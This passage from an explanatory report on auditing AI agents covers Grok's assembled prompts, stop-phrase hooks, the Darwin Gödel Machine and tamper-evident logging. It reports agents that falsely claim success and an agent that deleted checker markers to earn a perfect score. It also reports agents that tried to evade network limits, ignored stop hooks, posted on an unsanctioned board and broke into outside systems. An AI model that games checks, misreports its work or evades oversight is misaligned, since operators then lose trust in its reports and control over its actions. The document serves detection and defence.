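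Detecting Grok's failure in May would have taken far less data. If a fifth of replies had brought up the same unrelated topic, someone reading 20 random replies would have had a 99% chance of seeing at least one that did.

### Prompts assembled at run time

Often no file contains the exact text a model receives. Grok's published prompts, for example, are templates. The copy in Volcengine's *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版* (2025) includes some lines only if search is on and others only if memory is on, so these two settings alone produce four different prompts under one version number.

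Retrieved text can change a model's behaviour even when the prompt template stays the same. In mid-July 2025, xAI found that when asked for its surname, Grok 4 searched the web and picked up the "MechaHitler" meme. When people asked what it thought, it sometimes looked for the views of Musk or xAI, according to a company note quoted by Willison. An investigator would need the search results from that run, because the same search might return something else a day later.

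Each run should therefore have a record of the parts as well as the whole:

| Part | What to record |
|---|---|
| Template | Its hash and the position of every switch |
| Tool descriptions | A hash of the full list, with one stored copy |
| Memory | The entries loaded, and who or what wrote them |
| Retrieved text | A copy, its source and the time of retrieval |
| Settings | Model version, reasoning effort and any rule for deleting old text |
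| Assembled prompt | A hash of the final text before each model call |

The last hash will differ on almost every run if the prompt contains a date or a user's name, so runs can be grouped for comparison by the hashes of the template and tool descriptions instead. If an agent rewrites its own instructions or memory, the record should name the run that made the change as the author.

A separate program can also check the final hash by rebuilding the prompt from its recorded parts and comparing hashes. A mismatch means that the model received text from an unrecorded source, or that something removed text before it reached the model. Grok's obsolete instructions in July would have caused a mismatch. The program needs its own assembly code, because code shared with the harness might add the same stray text and produce a matching hash.

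### What outsiders can test

Outsiders can use published system prompts to test a model under earlier instructions. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes how reporters asked Grok 41 political questions through its API, using prompts that xAI had published at different times. By 11 July 2025, prompt changes had moved the answers to the right on more than half the questions, although answers on abortion and discrimination still leaned left. The test is good evidence about the published instructions, but it can't measure the effect of any unpublished text.

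If the prompt is secret, outsiders can still look for a change in the answers. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, asked a model the same questions several times under two prompts. They turned each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, averaged each set, and measured how similar the averages were. They repeatedly shuffled answers between the sets to see how often chance would produce such a large difference. Across all their experiments, the test caught 444 of 454 prompt changes and wrongly flagged 5 of 196 unchanged pairs.

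The tested prompt changes were ideological, such as telling a model that it was a Christian, so the results may not apply to small edits like a length limit. Repeated testing also increases the chance of a false alarm. At the 5% threshold used, daily tests of an unchanged model would have a 79% chance of producing at least one in a month.

Such a test also can't identify the cause of a change. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) found that Grok 3 took a position on abortion in at most 8% of its first answers in February 2026, while Grok 4.3 did so for 34% of strongly liberal users in July. The audit couldn't determine whether xAI intended the change. Grok 3 is no longer available, so nobody outside the company can repeat the February test.

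### Public or private prompts

Neumann and colleagues list several reasons for companies to keep prompts private, including protecting proprietary methods, making it harder for users to get around safety rules, and reducing the risk of prompt injection, in which someone hides commands in text that a model will read. But the 109 people they surveyed overwhelmingly wanted some transparency. The sample is small, and a preference for openness isn't evidence of how much an attacker would gain from it.

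System prompts are also less secret than they seem, since collections of leaked prompts circulate online. A safety rule that stops working once people have read it was already fragile. But neither a leaked prompt nor a model's own account of its instructions is good evidence for an audit. When Grok 4 Heavy appeared to refuse to reveal its prompt, Willison first reported this as deliberate, then added that it might be a display bug.

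The case for publishing system prompts is strongest for chatbots that answer the public on contested subjects. Users caught the February edit to Grok because they could read the prompt, and Neumann and colleagues used Anthropic's published prompts to trace how Claude's rules on sexual and violent fiction tightened. A company's internal coding agent affects fewer outsiders, and its prompt may describe private systems, so giving an auditor access may be enough.

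A company that keeps its prompt private could publish a hash of each new version, computed from the text plus a secret random string so that nobody can confirm a guess at the wording. If it later gave an auditor the text and the string, the auditor could verify that nobody had rewritten the prompt since. The auditor would still need the run records to see which text the model received. On the night of 7 July 2025, a hash of Grok's published prompt would have been correct but would not have revealed the added instructions.

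## Detecting agents that stop early or persist too long

During the Claude Code faults of spring 2026, some users complained that the agent kept stopping before finishing its work. In *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, the developer benvanik (2026) published counts from a script that recognised the agent's excuses for stopping and made it continue. Such counts are hard to interpret unless one distinguishes the ways a run can end, because an honest admission of failure and a false claim of success both leave the work undone.

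### How runs end

The agent's claim about the task and a check of the result are together enough to distinguish most of the ways a run can end. The minimal record proposed earlier has a field for each.

| Ending | Claimed outcome | Checked outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Finished | Complete | Passed |
| Openly given up | Not complete | Failed |
| Silently stopped | None | Failed |
| Stopped while claiming success | Complete | Failed |

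Silent stops include runs that hit a limit, which `audit.task.stop_cause` records.

An agent can also drift, meaning it replaces its task with a different one. In a Hacker News thread under a comment by Boris Cherny (bcherny) of Anthropic's Claude Code team, one user described asking Claude Code to delete a test that kept crashing, then finding it a few minutes later repeatedly trying to repair the test instead. The two outcome fields can miss drift because an agent may do the substitute task well and report it truthfully, so someone has to compare the work with the original request.

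Partial work is also easy to miss. The Tara Research Team (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents to review sets of files and compared their final reports with their transcripts. In 67.9% of runs, the agent didn't read every file. In 80.4% of those runs, it either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap, so about 55% of all runs ended with a misleading report. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that read everything.

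### How reliably can people label an ending?

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* sorted 1,730 failed customer-service runs by the wording of the agent's last message. It counted phrases such as "successfully" as claims of success and phrases such as "I cannot" as honest failures. By this method, 36% of the failures were false claims of success and 44% were honest. The other 21% matched both sets of phrases or neither.

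A manual check of 200 labels, half from each clear category, agreed with the phrase rules 91.5% of the time. The paper reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, which measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 as perfect agreement. With equal numbers of the two labels, 91.5% agreement gives a kappa nearer 0.83 or 0.84, which is still high. The check left out the ambiguous fifth of failures, where people would probably agree less.

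Studies also use the same term for different failures. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) classified its agents' runs using MAST, a published list of failure types, and put premature termination, meaning that an agent stops before completing the task, at 6.2%. *Toward Scalable Terminal Task Synthesis via Skill Graphs* (2026) found premature termination in 12.9% of failed runs, but used the term for agents that wrote their code and stopped without checking it. An agent that wrote a complete but faulty program and never ran it would clearly count in the second study but might not in the first, so the two percentages can't show which agents quit more often.

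### One developer's session logs

The analysis by benvanik covers 6,852 Claude Code session files from four software projects, dated 30 January to 1 April 2026. It accompanied a GitHub complaint by AMD's senior director of AI, which PC Gamer describes in *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'*. Claude wrote the text of the analysis, as benvanik acknowledges at the top.

The counts of early stops come from a hook, a script that Claude Code runs whenever the agent tries to end its turn. This hook searches the agent's last message for 49 phrases. At the first match, it blocks the stop and tells the agent to continue. The table gives the matches for 8–25 March.

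| Category | Matches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Denying responsibility for a fault | 73 | "not caused by my changes" |
| Asking permission to continue | 40 | "should I continue?" |
| Stopping early | 18 | "good stopping point" |
| Calling a fault a known limitation | 14 | "future work" |
| Blaming the length of the session | 4 | "getting long" |
| Stated total | 173 | |

The rows add up to 149, and a separate daily tally adds up to 176. The analysis explains neither difference. The categories are also rough, because the script checks for denials of responsibility first and stops at the first match. A message in which the agent blamed an old bug and then asked permission would count only as a denial. The count also leaves out repeated attempts to stop, because the hook lets the agent stop if it tries again in the same turn.

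The analysis by benvanik is weakest where it treats the reported rise in hook matches, from zero before 8 March, as evidence that the model got worse. The developer added each phrase after a specific incident, so the hook could not have caught the first use of any of them. Model requests also grew from 1,498 in February to 119,341 in March. At March's average of 1.4 matches per 1,000 requests, February would have produced about two matches. The analysis attributes a five- to tenfold increase in requests to running more agents on more projects, and much of the rest to retries and corrections after the model got worse.

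The busiest day, 7 March, makes the zero look even less reliable. The agents made 11,721 requests that day, which should have produced about 17 matches at the same average rate, but the hook recorded none. Either the agents' behaviour changed overnight or, more plausibly, the hook wasn't running yet. Searching the February transcripts for the same 49 phrases would help to settle this, but the analysis doesn't report one. The detailed January logs are gone because, according to benvanik, Claude deleted them.

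Other measures in the analysis account for the extra volume. The developer interrupted the agent 0.9 times per 1,000 tool calls in the period up to 12 February and 5.9 times from 8 to 23 March. Between the same periods, the number of files the agent read per edit fell from 6.6 to 2.0. These measures are better evidence of a real change, although the work had also spread from two parts of one project to ten projects.

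### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic disputed the part of the analysis that links a setting to reduced thinking. bcherny replied that the setting only hides the model's reasoning from the display, and he thought the missing text had probably misled Claude when it analysed the logs. He also confirmed two real changes: the lower default effort described earlier and, from 9 February, a new model that adjusted the length of its own thinking.

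His objection doesn't affect the phrase counts, which he didn't discuss, because the hook read the agent's closing messages and not its reasoning. Of the three faults that Anthropic later admitted, only the lower default effort was in effect between 8 and 25 March, so the other two can't have caused these stops.

Some of the matches may not have been faults. The hook treats every claim that a bug is "pre-existing" as false, on the grounds that all tests passed before the agent started. One user in the Hacker News thread replied that Claude had found and correctly described bugs that already existed in his projects. Estimating the hook's precision would require checking a sample of the 173 matches against the code as it was when each session began.

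### Five detectors on one run

The phrase hook is one of several ways to detect abandonment. Suppose a shop asks its coding agent to move five web pages to a new tax calculator. The run goes as follows:

- **Steps 1–5:** The agent reads the pages and writes a to-do list with one item for each.
- **Steps 6–12:** It converts the checkout and invoice pages, whose tests pass at step 12, and ticks them off.
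- **Steps 13–30:** It works on the refunds page, but the test keeps failing.
- **Step 31:** It restores the old refunds page and deletes that item from its list.
- **Steps 32–35:** It converts the subscriptions page and the test passes, but it forgets to tick the item off.
- **Steps 36–38:** It converts the gift-card page. The test fails because it needs an outside server that was already down when the run began.
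- **Step 39:** It ticks off gift cards, writes "All five pages now use the new calculator. The gift-card test failure is pre-existing", and stops.

The agent has abandoned the refunds page while claiming success. Each detector gives a different picture.

| Detector | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded stop reason | No alert, because the agent chose to stop | Misses the refunds page |
| Open subtasks at the end | Flags subscriptions | That page is finished, and refunds is no longer on the list |
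| 15 steps without a newly passing test | Fires at step 27 | Clears at step 35, when another page passes |
| Stop phrases | Fires on "pre-existing" | The statement is true, and the false claim about refunds goes unnoticed |
| Outside check of all five pages | Flags refunds and gift cards | The gift-card page may be fine |

Stop reasons are useful for finding runs that hit a limit, but an agent's own status report may be uninformative. In the AppWorld tests, two of the four agent designs reported success every time they finished, whatever the result, so *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* had to exclude them when it measured false claims. It also excluded 3,120 runs in which the agent stopped partway through and reported no status.

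A list of subtasks is more reliable if the harness builds it from the user's request and the agent can't edit it. In the shop's run, such a list would still include refunds. The Tara Research Team's file-review test works similarly. It compares the files the agent was supposed to read with those it opened. But many requests, such as "Make the site faster", don't specify subtasks that the harness can check.

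A limit on **steps without progress** must suit the model and the task. *Termination Lag* (Cim, Topcu and Kandemir, 2026) studied coding agents fixing software bugs from SWE-bench Verified. In runs where Qwen3-Coder, one of the models, fixed the bug correctly, it made its first edit at a median of step 30. A 15-step limit would have flagged at least half of those runs before the agent had changed any code. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) found that harder tasks distort comparisons of run length, and that the order in which an agent reads, edits and tests code separates successful from failed runs more consistently than run length does.

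A rule can use that order. In *Claude 4.7 is ignoring stop hooks* (2026), a Hacker News user describes a hook that blocks the agent from stopping if it has changed the source code since it last ran the tests. This would catch agents that stop without checking their work, whatever their final message says. The user posted because Claude 4.7 had begun to ignore the hook, so the log should also record what the agent did after each block.

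Stop phrases can work better than the shop's run suggests. In the customer-service tests, a simple classifier trained on the words in labelled runs reached an AUROC of 0.83 on unfamiliar tasks. No language-model judge did better than 0.65, even with the full task specification. On AppWorld, a classifier that saw only the sequence of calls reached 0.95. Agents that falsely claimed success there had often read data without changing any of it, a useful warning sign when the task requires a change. These classifiers learned from both successes and failures, whereas benvanik's list came only from incidents that had annoyed benvanik.

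**An outside check** is the strongest of the five because it doesn't depend on anything the agent wrote. It may also discourage false claims. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* reports that 45–47% of failures in two kinds of customer-service task involved a false claim of success, compared with 3% in a third kind, where a simulated customer could check the result independently. The tasks differed in other ways too, and the paper doesn't treat the comparison as proof that checking caused the difference. An outside check can't show whether the agent reported a failure honestly unless the log includes the agent's claim.

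*Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) states the same idea as a formal rule: a run ended too early if its last output doesn't meet the requirements for finishing the task. It also defines the opposite fault, in which an agent keeps acting after giving its final answer. A language model can check for either fault, but the customer-service results are a reason to prefer checking the database or code directly.

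### Working on after the task is done

An agent may also keep working after it has finished the task. Cim and colleagues saved each agent's code changes after every step. They then ran the official tests, which the agents never saw, on each distinct version to find the step at which a fix first became correct. The table gives medians for the runs that two models solved on SWE-bench Verified.

| | Qwen3-Coder | Laguna-XS.2 |
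|---|---|---|
| First correct fix | Step 30 | Step 38 |
| Agent stops | Step 48 | Step 95 |
| Steps after the first correct fix | 16 | 57 |
| Share of the run after the first correct fix | 35% | 60% |

Newer commercial models showed the same pattern, with a median of 54% of the run for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 36% for GPT-6 Luna.

Much of this extra work was reasonable, because an agent can't see the official tests and has to look for its own evidence that the fix works. Checking took up 48–63% of the additional steps. The main downsides are the added time and expense, along with a small risk of damage. In 1–8% of the runs that reached a correct fix, depending on the setting, the agent later broke it and ended with a wrong answer. An operator who stored only the final code would record these runs as ordinary failures and never learn that the agent had solved the task.

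Failed runs need a similar measurement, starting from the point at which the agent could no longer recover, but that point takes more work to find. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) had people annotate 1,794 runs, totalling more than 63,000 steps, to trace how failures began and developed. Checking for repeated commands is easier but catches only the most obvious cases. *Toward Scalable Terminal Task Synthesis via Skill Graphs* found that in 5.1% of failed runs, the agent repeated nearly the same command at least ten times until it ran out of steps.

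### Tasks that no model could solve

Persistence becomes more dangerous when an agent has no legitimate way to succeed. ExploitGym is a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on it exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board, and some broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face (covered in a later section). OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that 198 of the tasks have never been solved by any model, despite many attempts. These tasks make up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

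The two percentages imply that an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as one that some model had solved:

```
(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47
```

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 of them used the board, according to Redwood Research, which investigated the incident with METR. If the tasks were spread evenly, several thousand agents worked on unsolved ones, and most of those agents never posted.

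Difficulty may not be the whole explanation either. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to take part when they had more room to reason, and stuck agents tend to use more of it. A task that has never been solved also isn't necessarily impossible. ExploitGym suggests that some of its tasks can't be solved, but a future model may solve others.

OpenAI reports that its agents "rarely 'gave up'" on any of these tasks. Giving up openly is the right outcome when a task is impossible, because it stops the spending and tells the operator that something is wrong with the task. In an earlier training run, OpenAI unintentionally asked an agent to fill in a spreadsheet from online files that it couldn't reach. Reporting that the links didn't open would have exposed the mistake, but the agent instead spent a long time looking for a solution and tried to get around the network restrictions.

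Ordinary grading gives an agent little reason to send such a message. If the grader awards 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, stopping earns 0 and continuing earns s on average, where s is the chance of getting a pass by any route. Continuing is therefore better whenever s is above zero, even if the only remaining route is forbidden. If an honest stop earned 0.1, an agent that maximised its reward would stop once its chance of a pass fell below 10%. It would also abandon some hard tasks it could have solved, so the credit should depend on a reason that someone can check, such as a missing file.

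### When fewer agents give up

An agent's abandonment rate can fall without the agent improving. The figures below are for two versions of an invented agent, each tested on 800 solvable tasks and 200 impossible ones.

| Ending | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Finished | 640 | 660 |
| Openly given up | 220 | 60 |
| Silently stopped | 40 | 40 |
| Stopped while claiming success | 100 | 240 |

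The new version finished only 20 more tasks and made 140 more false claims of success. An operator who counted only open admissions would miss this and see the rate drop from 22% to 6%.

The problem is clearer when impossible and solvable tasks are counted separately. Suppose the old version openly gave up on 180 of the impossible tasks and 40 of the solvable ones, and the new version on 30 of each. The new version is slightly more persistent on solvable tasks, which is an improvement, but the share of impossible tasks on which it openly gives up has fallen from 90% to 15%. Live traffic is rarely labeled to show which tasks are impossible, so an operator who wants this comparison has to add some known impossible tasks to the test set.

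A hook like benvanik's could produce the same misleading improvement, because it blocks requests for permission without checking whether the agent has a good reason to ask. It also discourages the agent from asking for human help, an option that sharply reduced GPT-5's cheating in tests by Zhong and colleagues. A safer hook would let the agent stop when it names a specific obstacle, and pass that claim to an outside checker.

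## An agent that rewrote its own code: the Darwin Gödel Machine

Staff wrote the prompt changes at xAI and Anthropic, but some agents rewrite their own instructions and code. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) describes a coding agent that repeatedly edits its own harness and tests the result. In one experiment, a version of this agent earned a perfect score by deleting the markers that its developers used to detect made-up tool use. The developers could trace the deletion because the surrounding system, which the agent couldn't edit, recorded every change.

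### How the agent edits itself

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) takes its name from Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code only when it can prove that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are infeasible, so the DGM tests each change on programming tasks instead. The agent changes the software around its language model, such as tools, prompts and workflow, but not the model itself.

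The first agent had one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files. Each round then goes as follows:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few children.
2. A reasoning model usually reads the parent's log from a task it failed, and proposes a general improvement.
3. The parent implements the proposal in its own code, which produces a new agent.
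4. The new agent attempts 10 test tasks, then more if it does well.
5. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50.0% of a subset of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes included an editing tool that could replace a short passage instead of a whole file, and a routine that tried several solutions and picked the best. The changes also helped when the agents ran on a different model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent solved 59.5% of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0% for the first agent.

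The project's public logs contain each agent's parent, the failure that prompted the change, the proposal and the result on each task. He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, used these logs to check whether edits fixed the failures that prompted them. Of 145 edits, 12 (8.3%) did, while the same edits fixed 11.6% of the parents' other failures. The difference could be chance, but it gives no sign that edits were better at fixing the failures that prompted them. In simulations, edits with an average effect of zero could still produce the DGM's rise in scores, because the system builds on the ones that happen to help. The logged reason for an edit is therefore weak evidence of its effect, and an operator needs the result on every task to measure that effect.

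### A perfect score without markers

When its input was very long, the model behind the DGM sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text without calling the tool. In one example, it reported that six database tests had passed when it had run none. Sakana AI, which co-developed the system, adds in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that such text became part of the agent's context and that the agent later treated its changes as tested.

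Zhang and colleagues tested separately whether the DGM could fix this. The agent's code put markers in the log whenever a tool really ran. A hidden checker searched for those markers in the model's text, where they would appear only if the model was imitating a tool call. Each agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks. On each task, it could earn up to 1 point for a log without invented tool use. If the log had none, the agent could earn up to 1 more point for using tools in every model call.

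Over 150 rounds, one agent, node 96, reached an average score of 1.67 without cheating. Its ancestors had tried several approaches, such as removing invented tool calls from the model's text. Node 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two edits in its line of descent, but it hadn't solved the problem. Despite instructions not to change the markers, its last edit removed the code that wrote them, so the checker had nothing left to find.

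The edit replaced the marker lines with a differently formatted record of the same tool call, under the comment "Use structured format instead of text markers". The new record still held the tool's name, input and result. The change looks like routine tidying, so a reviewer would have to know what the markers were for to recognise the violation.

The archive linked node 114 to its parent and stored the changes between them, which narrowed the search from a whole codebase to a few lines. Sakana AI says this traceable lineage let its researchers catch the behaviour quickly. A perfect score after two edits was also a good reason to read the changes. Zhang and colleagues found that this kind of cheating was more frequent when agents could see the checker's code, but hiding the code didn't prevent it.

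The DGM's developers reported no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour in its agents. In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) later used a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to review the DGM's published changes. It flagged 63.1% of iterations for tampering. Their definition of tampering covers any edit that breaks a requirement such as accurate record-keeping, whatever the intent, so an accidental bug can count.

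That percentage is also hard to interpret because of Luna's errors. In tests with planted edits, Luna found 74.9% of the tampering and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless edits. A single iteration can contain many edits, and if one contained ten harmless edits and Luna's errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 48%. The audit's evidence on persistence is more useful, because some edits that Luna flagged in the first ten iterations were still present in the final best agents, with an average of 3.5 such findings in the DGM's.

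### What later systems keep

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends the DGM so that an agent can also edit the procedure that proposes its changes. The system keeps an archive of agents and their evaluations, and in the main experiments the rules for choosing parents and evaluating agents stayed fixed. Some agents built themselves a persistent memory and a way to track performance, which can help an agent improve, but an auditor shouldn't treat them as independent records. In the audit by Wang and colleagues, 59% of the findings for this system concerned evaluation code.

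Other successors keep similar archives. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) stores every agent's source code and test results in a family tree. University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) describes a system that can also replace its grader at checkpoints. The system then removes the old grader's scores so that they no longer guide the search. An operator should still keep those scores, with the grader's version, in a separate audit log, because without them nobody could later explain why the system chose a particular parent.

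Scores have risen since the DGM. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) cites a related system that reached 78.3% on 60 SWE-bench tasks, though with a newer model. It also describes AIDE², which keeps a rewrite only after a hidden evaluation. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) covers Live-SWE-Agent, which edits its own tools while it works on a task. An archive with one entry per finished version could miss such edits, so the harness would have to log each one as it happens.

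### Who writes the record

The marker experiment relied on two records. The agent's own code wrote the markers, and node 114 removed that code. The surrounding system wrote the archive, which the agent could not change. A record that an agent can write to is weak evidence about that agent, because the agent may have altered the record or the code that produces it.

Most operators have only the weak kind. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the framework. Records can also be incomplete without any tampering. In 19 of 28 runs, the unmodified SWE-agent harness left tool calls that the model had made out of its record. It had rejected some of the model's replies and saved neither the replies nor the rejections.

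Careful readers still miss many altered records. When Dai and colleagues altered one item in a copy of each of 115 records, the best of three language models flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals. A panel of people flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the originals.

### Recording from outside the agent

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a recorder that works from outside the agent's code. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature for running monitoring programs inside the operating system's kernel. One program captures the agent's exchanges with its model in readable form, at the point where the encryption software handles them. Another records system events, such as starting a program, opening a file or connecting to a server.

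AgentSight uses three kinds of evidence to link a model's reply to the events that followed:

- **Process ancestry:** if the agent starts a command shell and the shell starts a test program, AgentSight attributes both to the agent.
- **Timing:** it looks for events within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after a reply.
- **Matching text:** it looks for a file name, web address or command from the reply in the details of the event.

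A second language model then checks the combined trace for activity that doesn't fit the task. Combining the two streams is well suited to detecting invented tool use, such as a claim in the model's text that the tests passed when no test program started.

Zheng and colleagues present three case studies. In one, an agent that was supposed to build a program followed hidden instructions on a web page and sent a system file to an outside server. AgentSight merged 521 events into 37, and the second model flagged the agent's actions as inconsistent with its stated goal. In another, AgentSight detected an agent that kept repeating the same failed web search. In the third, it tracked six coding agents through 3,153 merged events and showed that they sometimes delayed each other by locking shared files. These cases show what the tool can detect, but they don't measure its recall or false-positive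 rate.

The researchers also measured how much AgentSight slowed Claude Code on three tasks.

| Task | Time without AgentSight | Time with AgentSight | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studying a codebase | 127.98 s | 132.33 s | 3.4% |
| Writing code | 22.54 s | 23.64 s | 4.9% |
| Compiling a codebase | 92.40 s | 92.72 s | 0.4% |

The average overhead is 2.9%, but the researchers ran each task only three times with AgentSight and three times without. An agent's running time varies from run to run, and the largest percentage reflects a difference of 1.1 seconds, so chance may explain part of it. The figures also exclude the price of the second model's analysis.

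AgentSight monitors from the kernel of one machine, so it can't record what a tool does on another. Its record that a process opened a file doesn't include the line that changed. The agent must also not have administrator rights, because it could use them to switch the recorder off.

Dai and colleagues give better evidence of how accurate outside recording can be. They logged model traffic, processes and file changes outside the harness, then compared this log with the harness's own record. With rules fixed before the runs began, the comparison caught 64 of 66 planted alterations. It raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records, although it found real gaps in 15 of them.

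They also built a harness that told the model a failed test had passed. The log of model traffic contained the same false result, so that log alone would not have revealed the failure. The log of processes revealed it in all 11 cases because it included the test program's exit code, a number that a program returns when it finishes.

### Comparing hashes with an approved baseline

An outside recorder shows that a process touched a file. To find out whether the file still has its approved contents, an operator can compare hashes. The baseline is a list of approved hashes, one for each component, stored where the agent can't write. A separate program recomputes the hashes and looks for differences. For the shop's coding agent, the baseline might look like this:

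| Component | What to hash | When a difference is acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Each harness file and installed package | Staff have released a new version |
| Prompts | The template and tool descriptions | The new text has an approval record |
| Memory | The full contents after every write | Every write since the last check has a log entry |
| Permissions | The list of allowed files, sites and commands, in a fixed order | An administrator approved the change |
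| Grader files | Each existing test, the scoring script and its settings | Never during a run |

Hashing each test separately lets the shop's agent add a new test without triggering an alert about the old ones. Keeping the permissions list in a fixed order prevents false alarms when a system returns the same permissions in a different order.

The program should compare hashes when the run starts, just before each reward call and when the run ends. If it checked only at the start and end, it would miss a grader file that changed during the run and then changed back.

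A baseline hash of the whole codebase would be useless in the DGM, because every new agent has different code by design. The developers would first have to move the marker code into its own protected file. Node 114's edit to that file would then have caused a mismatch before the node's score counted. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) goes further and recommends keeping grading scripts, tests and logs in read-only storage outside the agent's sandbox. That prevents direct edits, and hashing can still confirm that the protection works.

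The check shows only whether the file matches the approved version. It will always pass an approved grader that has a loophole, and when it finds a mismatch, it doesn't show who made the change or why.

### Chaining log entries

Someone could also change the logs after the run. A hash chain makes such changes detectable by including the previous entry's hash in the calculation of each new one:

```
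h(t) = H(h(t−1), event(t))
```

Here H is the hash function, h(t−1) is the previous hash and event(t) is the new entry. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces the method to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents.

Real logs use a function such as SHA-256, which is impractical to compute by hand, so the example below uses a toy function. It multiplies the previous hash by 31, adds a number that stands for the event, and keeps the remainder after division by 997. The starting value is 7, and the events come from the shop's discount run.

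| Event | Number | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The tests run and one fails | 12 | 31 × 7 + 12 = 229 | 229 |
| 2. The agent edits the test | 47 | 31 × 229 + 47 = 7,146 | 167 |
| 3. The tests run and all pass | 30 | 31 × 167 + 30 = 5,207 | 222 |

Suppose an auditor keeps a copy of the last hash, 222. If someone later changes event 2 to "the agent edits the pricing code", with the number 48, its hash becomes 168 and the final hash becomes 253. If someone deletes event 2, the final hash becomes 150. In both cases, the auditor can tell that the log has changed. A forger could easily find another event that gives the same hash with the toy function, but this is practically impossible with SHA-256.

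The auditor's copy is essential because anyone who controls the whole log can change event 2 and recompute every later hash, producing a consistent chain that ends in 253. Removing event 3 leaves a shorter chain that is also consistent. For this reason, the log checker in *BioFirewall* (2026), a biosecurity screening system, accepts a final hash and an entry count stored elsewhere. Including a secret key in the hash calculation also helps, provided the agent can't read it.

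Hash chains are very good at detecting later edits. In *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026), a chain with a secret key exposed all 500 planted changes, including modified, deleted and reordered entries. But they can't reveal an event that nobody recorded. If the shop's harness had never logged event 2, the chain would have ended in 150 from the start, and the auditor would have stored 150 as the correct value.

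Dai and colleagues tested this weakness by making a harness falsify its own chained log while writing it. The harness left out the model's reply in 14 runs and invented a sentence in another 14. The chain passed verification in all 28, while the outside log exposed every falsehood. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes another chained log, acknowledges this limit by listing completeness as something the system doesn't try to guarantee.

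This limit affects what an operator can claim. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) argues that one authentic entry can prove that an agent exceeded its permissions, if the list of those permissions is complete. To support a claim that the agent never exceeded them, the operator needs independent records that would have captured any violation.

### Permitted edits, forbidden edits and attempts

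Saving a customer's delivery preference to memory and rewriting a test are both self-modification, so an operator has to list the permitted edits before a monitor can flag the rest.

| Edit | A reasonable rule |
|---|---|
| Save a memory or a reusable skill | Permitted, with the content logged |
| Change its own code in an experiment like the DGM | Permitted inside the sandbox, except for protected files |
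| Change its standing instructions | Permitted only with approval |
| Widen its own permissions | Forbidden |
| Change its grader or audit logs | Forbidden |

The last two rules follow *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, which argues that a harness must never control its own permissions, grader or audit logs. It also warns about edits that look ordinary. In work it cites, a few poisoned training tasks led a self-modifying agent to write permanent rules that disabled security checks on later, harmless tasks. So even a permitted memory write needs a record of its content and source.

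An operator should log failed attempts as well as completed edits. If a control blocks an attempt, every file stays the same and the hashes match the baseline, so the comparison finds nothing. An attempt record needs the target, the requested change, the authority for it and whether a control blocked it. The minimal record proposed earlier already has fields for the target and for permission, but its before-and-after hashes can't describe a change that never happened. For node 114, a fuller record might be:

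```
audit.change.target     = "coding_agent.py: tool-use markers"
audit.change.requested  = "Replace markers with structured format"
audit.change.authority  = "none; task instructions forbid it"
audit.change.permitted  = false
audit.change.blocked    = false
```

The operator should store the full proposed change alongside this summary, since the agent's own description may be misleading. Permission and blocking need separate fields because each combination calls for a different response:

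| | Blocked | Not blocked |
|---|---|---|
| **Permitted** | A control is too strict or faulty | Normal operation |
| **Forbidden** | The control worked; review the attempt | A violation occurred; check its effects |

The component that allows or refuses the edit should log the request before the edit goes ahead, then add the outcome. The request is then still on record if the run crashes in between. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that makes these decisions on a separate machine, keeps the keys and rules off the agent's own machine, and adds each decision to a chained log.

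If an agent tries to edit a file through a script, a recorder at the operating-system level can record which file it tried to change. A single blocked attempt may be an honest mistake, so reviewers should read the steps around it before they infer a motive. Repeated attempts to edit a log or grader deserve more suspicion. The next section covers attempted log tampering at OpenAI.

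## What the logs showed in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

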